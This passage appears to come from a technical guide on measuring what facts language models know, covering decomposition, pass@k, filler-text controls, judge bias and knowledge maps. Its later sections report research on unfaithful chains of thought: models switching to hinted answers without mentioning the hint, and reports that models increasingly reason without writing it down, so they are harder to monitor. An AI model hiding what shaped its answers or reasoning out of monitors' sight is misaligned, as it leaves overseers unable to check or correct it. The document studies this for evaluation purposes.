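If the gain comes from breaking up a question, it should disappear on questions that can't be broken up. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on mostly single-hop questions, with thinking on and off. The test used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels.

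They measured success with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If a model gives n answers, of which c are right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For a question that a model gets right 5 times out of 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. Accuracy on one attempt shows what a user would get. Pass@k with a large k is closer to asking whether the model can produce the answer at all.

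Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, often by more at high k, and nearly doubled some values for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. If thinking only made likely answers more reliable, the curves with and without it should have converged as k grew. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking brings out answers that are effectively out of reach without it. However, part of the difference could come from guessing. Each attempt with thinking follows a different line of text, which may lead to more varied answers, and varied guesses raise pass@k at high k even if the model knows nothing more. This effect is limited on EntityQuestions because its answers are hard to guess.

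They found no evidence that complex questions gained more than simple ones. SimpleQA-Verified labels the questions that need several steps or some reasoning, and the confidence intervals for the gains on these questions and on the rest overlapped. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the interval for complex questions included zero. Only about a tenth of the questions were multi-step, and they were not matched with simpler versions of themselves, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. Still, an evaluator can't assume that when a model improves by working in steps, the steps are the reason.

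#### Meaningless text

To test whether the content of the thinking mattered, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this filler raised single-attempt accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, to 26.2%, and by 9.7 points on EntityQuestions, to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so being in thinking mode doesn't explain the whole gain. As in the multi-hop tests described earlier, the filler probably helps because more text gives the model more computation before it answers.

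On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then shrank. No amount of filler matched real thinking across the range of k, and Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the total gain to what the model writes. Their single-attempt figures suggest a larger role for computation than that. On slightly smaller versions of the two sets, ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9%, not far above the filler.

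Sub-answers are usually only a few words long, so the extra text may add little. The effect may be greater in incremental answering with thinking on, because the model can do a separate round of thinking for each sub-question, so a question split into four gets four rounds instead of one.

#### Related facts

Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether related facts help a model recall an answer, an effect they call factual priming. They used another model to extract the facts from Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking, then removed any that only repeated the question or gave away the answer. They gave Gemini the remaining list with thinking off, or put the list in place of its thinking. Both ways, the facts helped considerably more than filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, a short list in place of the thinking did as well as the full thinking. When the researchers removed every fact that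 mentioned the answer at all, the remaining facts still helped more than filler, but by a smaller margin.

In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. It answered "Jitari Malla" with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the prompt included the facts from that list, without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. When filler of the same length replaced those facts, it named the seventh king.

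An evaluator who asked for each king in turn would produce much the same list. The model's tenth answer would depend partly on the previous nine, so the evaluator could not tell whether the model would have recalled Birendra without them. The earlier answers also rule out nine wrong ones, which makes guessing easier.

Researchers can isolate the effect of such facts by changing nothing else. In Ying, Yang and colleagues' *From Storage to Access* (2026), a trained copy of a small model adds facts to an incomplete set of retrieved ones, and an untrained copy answers from the result. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of multi-hop questions was 24.4% from the retrieved facts alone and 31.3% with the additions. Since the untrained copy and the retrieved facts stayed the same, the additions must have made the difference. But Ying and colleagues rewarded the trained copy whenever the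 final answer was right, and nothing they describe prevents it from adding the answer itself as a "fact" for the untrained copy to repeat.

#### Invented facts

Facts that a model writes for itself can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 samples of thinking per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of samples whose facts were all correct and in 26.4% of those with at least one invented fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

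Hard questions could explain this gap, because they may lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers. The researchers compared samples for the same question and plotted accuracy with invented facts against accuracy with correct ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. This suggests invented facts do some harm, but much less than the raw gap implies. Even these slopes may exaggerate the harm, since a question needed only ten samples of each kind to be included, and noise in such small groups tends to flatten a fitted line.

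### Another chance to be right

A model that answers partly at random will sometimes succeed on a second try whatever the evaluator does in between, and a success that follows a decomposition will look like knowledge that the decomposition uncovered. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly on any attempt. It will fail about 60 of them on the first attempt. If the evaluator then writes decompositions for those 60 that have no effect, the model will still get about 24 right. If the evaluator tries three such decompositions per question and counts the question as correct when any of them succeeds, the number rises to about 47.

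This may explain many of the apparent successes in the strongest models. Madhwal and colleagues sorted the cases where direct and assistive answers disagreed:

| Result | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only the assistive answer was right | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Only the direct answer was right | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Both answers were wrong | 67.1% | 66.5% |

The decomposition appeared to hurt these models as often as it helped them. By selecting only the cases that fit, an evaluator could argue either that the models had hidden knowledge or that decomposition makes them forget. Some of the changes in each direction may be real effects, but chance would produce the same balance. In one case where decomposition apparently helped, GPT-5.1 changed its date for the opening of the first Starbucks from March 31, 1971 to March 30. Chance can't explain the results for older models such as Qwen2.5-72B,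 whose accuracy rose by more than 25 points on one set.

### What "had the knowledge" can still mean

Some of these objections are more serious than others. If a sub-question contains a name, the model's success is no evidence that it knew the name. But filler text and facts that the model writes add no outside information. If the model then gives a fact that it is unlikely to have guessed or worked out, the fact must have been encoded in its parameters, even though the model couldn't recall it when asked directly. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking recovers many more stored facts than unstored ones.

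What a model can recall also depends on instructions and training unrelated to the particular fact. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added the words "think step-by-step" to prompts for models that already reasoned by default. This raised the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 60.1% to 61.2%. It slightly lowered the model's score in mathematics, which suggested to them that training had taught the model to reason well about mathematics but less well about what it remembers. The contrast did not hold for GPT-5.2, which improved at both.

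Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B by rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. It scored 70.0% on TriviaQA questions outside its training set and improved by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. Its written reasoning did not look any better, but it often reached the right answer sooner. They point out that the text that best helps a model recall a fact need not be a logical argument, or even make sense to a reader.

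Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, got larger gains without any written reasoning. They rewarded models for correct one-hop answers and tested them only on facts absent from the training set. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. The trained models correctly answered 6–13% of the questions that the untrained models had got wrong in all 128 sampled answers. The untrained models could also produce most of the facts that training brought out, but they needed up to 256 attempts.

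So even 128 failures in a row don't prove that a fact is missing, and Yang and colleagues conclude that some of these facts were stored but deeply suppressed. Part of the gain could come from better guessing, because training may have taught the models what kind of answer the benchmark expects or which of several plausible names to prefer. Guessing can also inflate results when a model gets many attempts, because it will eventually get some answers right by chance.

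Saying that a model "had the knowledge" doesn't help predict what the model will do if the phrase covers anything that some prompt or further training could bring out. Reporting which help the model needed is more informative. For example, others can check the claim that GPT-5.1 gave 1992 when it saw the sub-questions but not when asked directly. That one pair of answers can't support the explanation that GPT-5.1 knew the year all along.

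### When an early mistake makes a model look ignorant

Decomposition can also hide knowledge. When Madhwal and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Pro directly for the birth date of the artist who did the cover of *The Savage Frontier*, it gave the correct answer, August 5, 1948. In the assistive version, it first named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson, and then gave Parkinson's birth date. It failed both sub-questions when marked against the reference answers, but its only mistake was naming the wrong artist, and nobody asked it when the right one, Larry Elmore, was born.

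Such mistakes compound along a chain. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of recalling each of four facts, independently of the others, and one wrong answer makes all later answers wrong. If each sub-question uses the model's own previous answer, the model gets the last one right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). These results would make the model seem to know less about each successive fact, although it is equally likely to recall each one.

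A wrong earlier answer may hurt a model's performance more than a missing one. In CADET's task of counting notes in sheet music, models given all but one of the perception answers lost 4–16% of their successes. When that answer was wrong instead of missing, they lost 27–73%. The wrong answers were random, so a model's own mistakes might do more or less harm.

SciCode limits this problem by letting each step use the reference solutions to the earlier ones. For factual questions, the equivalent is to put the correct name in the next sub-question. It helps to run the chain once with the correct names, to see which facts the model can supply, and again in a separate conversation with the model's own answers, to see how far it gets alone.

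Decomposition can lead a model away from the expected answer even when it gets the earlier steps right. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the expected answer, the Wilshire Grand Center, when asked directly for the tallest building in the state where Yosemite is. With the sub-questions, it correctly named California but then chose the Salesforce Tower. Because it knew the state, this case doesn't fit Madhwal and colleagues' suggestion that a model that does better on the direct question may have used a shortcut without knowing the intermediate facts. The Wilshire Grand is taller only if its spire counts, so the model may have switched between two defensible answers.

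### Controls and the objections they answer

The same model should have the same thinking setting and the same number of worked examples in every condition. Beyond that, each objection needs its own comparison:

| Control | Objection it answers | Result that would support the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the direct question again, as often as the model gets to try the decomposed version | Several attempts raise the chance of a hit | Retries succeed as often as the decomposition |
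| Decompose the questions that the model got right as well as those it got wrong | The evaluator counted only the gains | It loses about as many right answers as it gains |
| Add the sub-questions to the direct question, but have the model give only the final answer | The sub-questions reveal the plan | Accuracy rises without any written sub-answers |
| Replace the names in the decomposition with invented ones | The wording gives away the answer | The model still gives the original answer |
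| Give the decomposition to a model that lacks the facts | The wording gives away the answer | That model succeeds too |
| Put filler of the same length in place of the sub-questions and sub-answers | Extra text gives extra computation | Filler helps as much as the decomposition |
| Ask each sub-question in a new conversation, without the earlier answers | Earlier answers prime later ones | The model fails facts that it gave in the longer conversation |
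| Run the chain with the model's own answers and again with correct ones | An early mistake spoils later answers | Later answers improve with correct names |

The idea for the invented names comes from *MemoReason* (2026), which pairs factual reasoning questions with fictitious ones of the same structure. Models did clearly worse on the fictitious versions, even though both kinds are meant to require the same reasoning. In a closed-book test, a model can't have learned anything about an invented singer. If the evaluator replaces Kevin Drew with an invented singer and the model still names the Toronto Coach Terminal, it must be getting the answer from something other than knowledge of the singer.

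Suppose an evaluator runs some of these controls on 100 questions that a model failed. The model answers 20 correctly when asked again, 26 with filler, 33 with the sub-questions but no written sub-answers, and 45 with the full decomposition. A second attempt alone would account for 20 of the 45 successes, and the plan and extra text may account for another 13. That leaves 12 that seem to depend on writing out the sub-answers. Without the controls, all 45 would look like hidden knowledge. These totals don't show which questions depended on the written sub-answers, so to make a claim about a single question, the evaluator has to repeat each condition several times on that question.

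Asking the direct question again takes the least work of these controls and should come first. If retries do as well as the decomposition, the evaluator has no remaining gain to explain and can skip the controls for leakage, priming and computation.

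## Whether written reasoning steps show what the model used

These controls take many calls to the model. An evaluator could avoid most of these calls by asking the whole question once, letting the model write out its reasoning, and reading the sub-questions and facts from that chain of thought. Suppose a model answers the future-wife question by naming Harriet Lane and her mother Jane, then James Garfield and his mother Eliza Ballou, and concluding that the name is Jane Ballou. This chain of thought alone may not justify marking all these facts as known or concluding that the model combined them to get the answer.

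Both conclusions could be wrong. Normally, when a model writes a hard-to-guess name that isn't in the prompt, it has almost certainly stored the name. But a model that had memorized "Jane Ballou" from a published copy of the question could work backward, taking one mother's first name and the other's maiden name from the answer.

Reading knowledge off a chain of thought assumes that the steps are true, that they establish the answer, and that they produced it. A chain can have any of these properties without the others:

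| Property | How to check it | A chain that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are true | Compare each step with reliable sources | It gives Harriet Lane's mother's name as Eliza |
| The steps establish the answer | Read the question, the steps and the answer together | It never mentions Harriet Lane's mother but still ends with "Jane Ballou" |
| The steps produced the answer (the chain is faithful) | Change the steps or the prompt and see whether the answer changes | It is correct and complete, but the model had memorized the answer |

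Faithfulness is the hardest property to check, because a model can write the same reasoning steps, word for word, whether it used them to reach its answer or made them up to fit it.

### Steps that are true but miss the answer

In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) measured how often a chain's steps are all sound but fail to establish the answer. They gave three open models 866 multi-hop questions, along with documents containing the facts needed to answer them. Human annotators checked the 2,598 responses. A step counted as supported if the documents and the earlier steps backed it up. A chain counted as sufficient if it addressed the question and if its claims, taken as true, established the model's answer.

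| | Sufficient | Not sufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step supported | 1,914 | 145 | 2,059 |
| At least one step unsupported | 371 | 168 | 539 |
| Total | 2,285 | 313 | 2,598 |

Chu and colleagues call the 145 cases in the top row the local-global gap. In 69 of them, the model worked out the right answer and then gave a different one. For example, one question asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, was born in 1926 and Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, in 1960. It added that Jewison was born first, then answered "Please Give". In another 51 cases, the model pursued something other than what the question asked for, and in the remaining 25 it didn't get as far as the right answer.

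Reading the chain is useful in the *Moonstruck* case because it shows that the model had both birth dates and compared them correctly. An evaluator who saw only the answer might look for a missing date. A chain directed at the wrong target is much less useful, because its steps may all be true without being evidence that the model knows the facts the question required.

Software that checks each claim against the evidence is poor at finding these cases. Chu and colleagues tried three such checkers, each set to flag at most 5% of the 1,914 sound and sufficient chains. The best caught 11.0% of the 145 cases, compared with about 5% for random flagging. The low rate isn't surprising, since every step in these 145 chains is supported. The same checker caught 40.8% of the chains that contained an unsupported step.

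Judges that checked for a specific fault did better. One judge model was given the question and the chain but not the evidence, and caught two-thirds of the chains with the wrong target. Another checked whether the chain established the answer, and caught 56.5% of the cases where the model had worked out the right answer but given a different one. An evaluator using both judges would still miss many of these chains.

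A correct answer doesn't guarantee a sound chain either. The models answered 2,114 of the questions correctly, but only 1,914 responses had a chain that was both supported and sufficient, so at least 200 correct answers had a faulty chain. These rates come from small models that were given the documents. Unsupported steps would probably be more common in a closed-book test, where a model has to supply the facts itself.

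### Why the judge shouldn't see the reference answer

Stronger models also reach right answers through false steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step.

They then asked eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, to look for errors in the solutions, with and without the reference answer. Seeing the answer raised the models' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, from 0.637 to 0.796. The improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers. For the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the share flagged fell by about eight percentage points, a change small enough to be due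 to chance.

A further test showed how heavily the judges relied on the answer they were given. Yeadon and colleagues took solutions with wrong answers and told the judges that those answers were correct. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. When the judges got sound solutions but were told that a wrong answer was correct, they flagged them 58 points more often. In 83% of these newly flagged cases, they claimed to have found an error in an intermediate step.

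An evaluator who uses a judge model to read facts from a chain of thought should therefore not show the judge the reference answer. Otherwise, the judge may approve a false fact because the answer is right, or reject a true one because the answer is wrong. The exact figures are less certain, because errors in physics solutions are hard to agree on. Yeadon and colleagues' two sets of labels, one from physicists and one from a debate between models, agreed on whether a solution contained an error in only 79% of cases. But the effect of swapping the answer is too large for disputed labels to explain, especially since the solutions stayed the same.

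### Testing whether the steps matter

Checking the steps for truth and sufficiency leaves open whether they produced the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues appear to have been the first to test directly whether decomposition helps with this. They used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One question was whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon Great Dane, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. They compared three ways of writing out the reasoning:

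- In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons in continuous text. It estimates that Scooby weighs about 150 pounds, describes the pouch as the size of a small pillowcase, and concludes that he wouldn't fit.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes sub-questions and answers them in a single response. It asks what kind of animal Scooby is, how big a Great Dane is, and how big a kangaroo's pouch is.
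- In factored decomposition, or incremental answering, the model again writes the sub-questions itself but answers them in separate calls. A final call shows it the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers.

They then tested how much the final answer depended on the written reasoning. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked the model for an answer. If the answer stays the same with most of the reasoning missing, it may not depend on the missing steps. In another test, they had the model insert a mistake into one step, rewrite the steps that followed, and answer based on the altered reasoning.

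In a third test, the user's prompt suggested a wrong answer and asked what the model thought. If the model adopts the suggestion without mentioning it in its reasoning, the reasoning can't be a full account of how the model reached its answer. In the samples that Radhakrishnan and colleagues read, the model never mentioned the suggestion.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
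|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The sensitivity score in the second row is roughly the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning.

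Factored decomposition did best on all three tests of faithfulness, but the reasons seem to differ between tests. The question-and-answer format accounts for most of the greater sensitivity to mistakes, because chain-of-thought decomposition, which uses that format in a single response, came close to the factored version. The format made little difference when the researchers cut the reasoning short, and with it the model was even more easily swayed by the user's suggestion. The separate calls seem to explain the improvement on those two tests.

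Factored decomposition scored 4.2 points lower in accuracy than an ordinary chain of thought, but still beat the 79.7% that the model scored with worked examples and no reasoning. When the user suggested a wrong answer, however, factored decomposition was the most accurate method, at 72.6%, against 64.7% for an ordinary chain of thought. The methods differed little when the bias came instead from worked examples whose correct answer was always "A".

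An answer that stays the same after a change to the reasoning doesn't prove that the model ignored the reasoning. The change may not affect the answer. For example, Scooby still won't fit in the pouch if the inserted mistake is that Great Danes weigh 100 pounds. The model may also notice a mistake and correct it in a later step. The test is more informative when the change should lead to a particular new answer. If the chain says that Garfield's mother was born Eliza Allison instead of Eliza Ballou, a model that relies on the chain should answer "Jane Allison".

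A changed answer shows that the model uses the text in front of it, but the model might have reached its original answer some other way if nobody had asked it to write its reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's broader objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct record of the model's reasoning to compare with what it wrote. They also tested only one model, which is now long out of date.

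### What separate calls can't rule out

Separate calls should help because they limit the information the model can use. A model that gets only "How big is an average kangaroo pouch?" can't adjust the size to suit a conclusion about Scooby-Doo, because the prompt leaves out the original question, the answer choices and the user's suggestion. If it gives a pouch depth of 12 inches, an evaluator can treat that as the answer to an ordinary probe about kangaroos.

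But the same model wrote the sub-questions, with the original question in its input. If it was biased toward "yes", it could write a sub-question about the size of a newborn Great Dane instead of an adult one. Every sub-answer would then be true and come from a separate call, but together they would support a conclusion the model had already reached. The wording of a sub-question can also pass on the bias. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected separate calls to help only if the sub-questions were free of bias.

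The final call is another weak point because the model sees the original question again and can ignore sub-answers that don't fit. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the sub-answers sometimes supported more than one choice, but the model could still pick the right one without explaining why. Its choice must then have depended on something other than the written sub-answers.

The evaluator can avoid both problems by writing the sub-questions and having software do the final step, so that the sub-answers determine the result. This shows what the model can do with the evaluator's steps, not how it answers the question when a user asks it directly. The method may be enough to map the model's knowledge, but it can't explain why the model gave a particular answer in an earlier conversation.

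### Models trained to reason

The model in those tests wrote out its reasoning only when prompted to. Current models usually reason before they answer, and much of their training rewards them for reaching the right answer that way. This might make their written reasoning more faithful, since a model that depends on its reasoning to reach the answer is more likely to follow it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into prompts. When a hint led the model to switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training with rewards for correct answers made the chains of thought more faithful at first, but the improvement leveled off.

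A name that leaks from a sub-question is much like one of these hints. If Harriet Lane's name appears earlier in the conversation, a model may copy it and write "The fifteenth first lady was Harriet Lane" without mentioning the source. The chain would look the same if the model had recalled the name from its training, so reading the chain can't replace the controls for leakage.

Other studies are more favorable, at least in comparison with older models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study used only one benchmark and one kind of hint, which suggested that the user preferred some answer. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that a model's thinking may be more faithful than the explanation it gives with its answer. This matters because some developers show outsiders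 only the explanation or a summary of the thinking.

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions. For example, a model might say "yes" when asked whether Edison Chen was born before Kwok Kin Pong, and "yes" again when asked whether Kwok was born before Chen, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be faulty, and the pattern suggests that the model was inclined to say "yes" whatever the dates were. Arcuschin and colleagues found that thinking models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

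A chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (2025) examined whether a monitor, usually another model, could detect particular features of a model's behavior. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the chain did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Models that thought for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. These results support using a chain to find out what may have gone wrong, but not treating it as a complete list of the facts the model used.

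A chain of reasoning is better evidence of what the model used when the question is too hard for the model to answer without one. If the model repeatedly fails with thinking off and succeeds with it on, the thinking probably helped. Even then, some of the help may have come from the extra computation rather than the facts in the text, as the tests with filler showed.

### Facts that never appear in the chain

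As models improve, they can answer more questions without written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One test used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

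OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a written chain to ordinary progress in building models, namely initial training that makes them better at predicting text and some changes to their architecture. AISI's problems were mathematical, so the figures in minutes don't carry over to factual questions, but the strongest models have also become better at answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning.

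A fact missing from the chain may still be in the model, and the model may have used it. Suppose a chain for the future-wife question begins with "Harriet Lane's mother was called Jane" and never mentions James Buchanan. Buchanan is so well known that the model almost certainly has information about him, but the chain doesn't show whether the model identified Lane through him without writing his name or went straight from "fifteenth first lady" to Lane. Less famous facts can be left out in the same way, and it would be harder to notice the mistake of concluding that the model lacks them.

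Models can also use information that they fail to give when asked for it. Gemma-3-27B seemed to do this in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, where it answered two-hop questions correctly but couldn't name the bridge entity. To test whether the model was relying on the document that named the bridge entity, the researchers placed other documents between it and the document containing the answer. Documents on similar topics lowered the model's scores more than unrelated ones did.

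This fits the researchers' earlier evidence that the model was using the first document in some way. It is weaker evidence that the model identified the bridge entity internally, because documents on similar topics would also confuse a model that was only matching words. Either way, failing the sub-question doesn't show that the model didn't use the information.

In the reverse case, Gemma answered both sub-questions correctly but got the whole question wrong. Up to 18% of the wrong answers were of this kind. Because that figure is a share of wrong answers, it isn't a compositionality gap. Telling the model to think step by step fixed only some of these failures. Giving it the sub-questions in order and then its own answers to them worked better, raising the average F1 score from 7.16% to 39.77%.

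Some of that gain may have come from giving the model another try, but step-by-step prompting also gave it another try and helped less. The researchers suggest that the model's own explanations may use different steps from those the question requires. If so, the steps a model writes don't have to match an evaluator's sub-questions, even when the model can answer every one of them.

If a model's written reasoning leaves out a fact, an evaluator still has to ask for that fact in a new conversation to find out whether the model can recall it. A correct answer shows that it can, but not that it used the fact to answer the original question.

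## How to turn the answers into a map of what the model knows

After asking a model for each fact separately, an evaluator can combine the answers into a map. The map records which facts a set of complex questions requires, which of those facts the model can supply and under what conditions, and whether the model can also answer the complex questions themselves. The map depends on the complex questions as much as on the model, so the evaluator has to choose them as carefully as the wording of the prompts that test each fact.

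### From a sample of questions to a map

Suppose an evaluator has a log of the questions that people put to a chatbot. The procedure then runs roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the questions and record how often each one occurs.
2. Set aside the questions that have only background prerequisites, such as "Why did Oasis break up?", and count them.
3. Break each remaining question into sub-questions and check that they keep its meaning.
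4. Merge sub-questions that ask for the same fact, and note which user questions need it.
5. Ask for each fact in at least two wordings, eight times each, with thinking off and again with thinking on. Use a new conversation every time, and fill in the correct bridge entities.
6. If the model fails, and the text from which it probably learned the fact is available, try an encoding task.
7. Ask each whole question eight times in each thinking setting, in conversations that contain none of the sub-questions.
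8. If the model succeeds only with the decomposition, run the controls for leakage and repeated attempts.
9. Sort the facts by profile (recalled directly, recalled with thinking, and so on). Sort the whole questions by whether the model answered them correctly and whether it knew their parts.
10. Have a person check a sample of the grades, then report the results with their uncertainty.

Step 5 leaves out the reversed questions that Calderon and colleagues used, because a complex question usually needs each fact in only one direction. More facts will therefore count as known than under their definition, so the results aren't comparable with theirs. They put the cost of profiling one of the strongest models on their 2,150 facts at about $500, or 23 cents per fact, and the cost here should be similar or lower.

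Long questions need the most care in step 3. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B recovered 92% of the reference steps for two-hop questions but only 59% for four-hop ones, mostly because it wrote too few steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 97% and 92%. If a decomposition omits a step, nobody tests the fact behind it, and the model may seem to know every part of a question when it doesn't.

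Merging is hard because two sub-questions can have the same answer without asking for the same fact. "Who was the second US president to die by assassination?" and "Which US president did Charles Guiteau shoot?" both lead to James Garfield, but a model might know only one of these facts. Software also makes merging mistakes. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) describe a tool that collects facts from a language model and has a model merge different names for the same thing. They checked 61 merges and estimated that 78% were right. Most of the errors joined related things, such as "sun god" and Shamash, a particular sun god. A more cautious setting made fewer wrong merges but left 1,104 entries about ancient Babylon instead of 662.

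Chance also affects which category some facts are put in. If a model has a 55% chance of giving a fact on each attempt, it will be right on more than half of eight attempts only about 48% of the time. Another evaluator could easily put that fact in a different category. It is safer to mark facts near the cutoff as unstable than to assign them to one category.

### Choices that change the map

The evaluator has to decide whether to count each fact once or every time a user needs it. Imagine that users ask 100 two-part questions, which require 80 distinct facts. Twenty popular facts account for 140 of the 200 parts, and 60 rare facts appear once each. The model knows 19 of the popular facts, which cover 133 parts, and 36 of the rare ones. It therefore knows 55 of the 80 facts (69%) but can answer 169 of the 200 parts (84.5%). The 84.5% figure is the one to use for judging how well the model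 serves these users, while 69% is a better measure of how much of the material it has learned.

Questions that can't easily be broken into simpler ones should stay in the report as a separate category. If 30 of 100 user questions ask "why" or "should", the map describes only the other 70, and a reader who isn't told this will assume it covers them all. Removing ambiguous questions also reduces what the map covers, by an amount that varies between sources. When preparing their benchmarks, Madhwal and colleagues removed 8.7% of the questions they had sampled from HotpotQA but only 0.7% of those from Mintaka.

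Sub-questions can also be skewed toward well-known facts, because an evaluator needs reference answers and these are easiest to find for subjects with long Wikipedia articles. The risk is greatest with background prerequisites, because the evaluator has to choose which ones to ask about. For the Oasis question, it is easier to ask when the band formed than what happened backstage in Paris.

If sub-questions drift toward popular facts, they can overstate how much a model recalls. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, Gemini-3-Pro without thinking recalled about 85% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63% of the rare ones. If users need equal numbers of each, the model should recall about 74% of them. If four-fifths of the sub-questions concern popular facts, measured recall rises to about 80%. Drift also hides some of the benefit of thinking, which raised recall by 20.1 points for the rare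 facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. To detect drift, an evaluator can compare the page views of the subjects in the original questions with those of the subjects in the sub-questions.

Grading errors matter most when the model is good. Suppose a model gives the right answer to 980 of 1,000 probes, and the grader wrongly rejects 2% of right answers. The map will show about 40 gaps, half of them grading errors. If a person rechecks only the failures, the score can only rise, so the rechecked sample should also include answers that passed. Lenient rules can make a grader accept wrong answers. Madhwal and colleagues' judge accepts numbers within 5% of the reference, except for dates, so it would accept 500 as the difference between two players' home run totals when the reference answer is 519.

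To estimate the uncertainty from sampling, the evaluator can draw a new sample of the same size from the user questions, allowing repeats, and recalculate the results. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results give an interval. Each question drawn should include all its sub-questions. Treating the 200 parts in the example as independent would usually make the interval too narrow, because one popular fact can affect many questions. The interval doesn't account for bad decompositions or a biased grader, because these would distort every draw in the same way.

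### Asking the model to list what it knows

A map built from questions can't show facts that nobody asked about. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this availability bias, and tried to avoid it by having GPT-4o-mini list what it knew. They began by asking for facts about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, each written as a subject, relation and object, such as "Bush, affiliation, MIT". They then asked about MIT and every other new name in the answers, and repeated this to a depth of ten rounds.

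The process took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and produced GPTKB, a database of 101 million statements about 2.9 million subjects. About 70% of a sample of these subjects had no entry in Wikidata, the database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. GPTKB also contained kinds of facts that Wikidata doesn't record, such as people's hobbies. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1 for $14,000. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a version of the process that merges duplicates while building the database, which has 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million subjects.

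Some of the statements on such a list are false. Another model checked a sample from the original GPTKB against web search results and rated 31% of the statements true, 61% plausible, and the rest implausible or false. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found that about 75% of the statements from GPT-4.1 were true. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and they concluded from the gap that benchmarks overstate its accuracy. But MMLU is multiple choice and covers different material, so both figures could be right.

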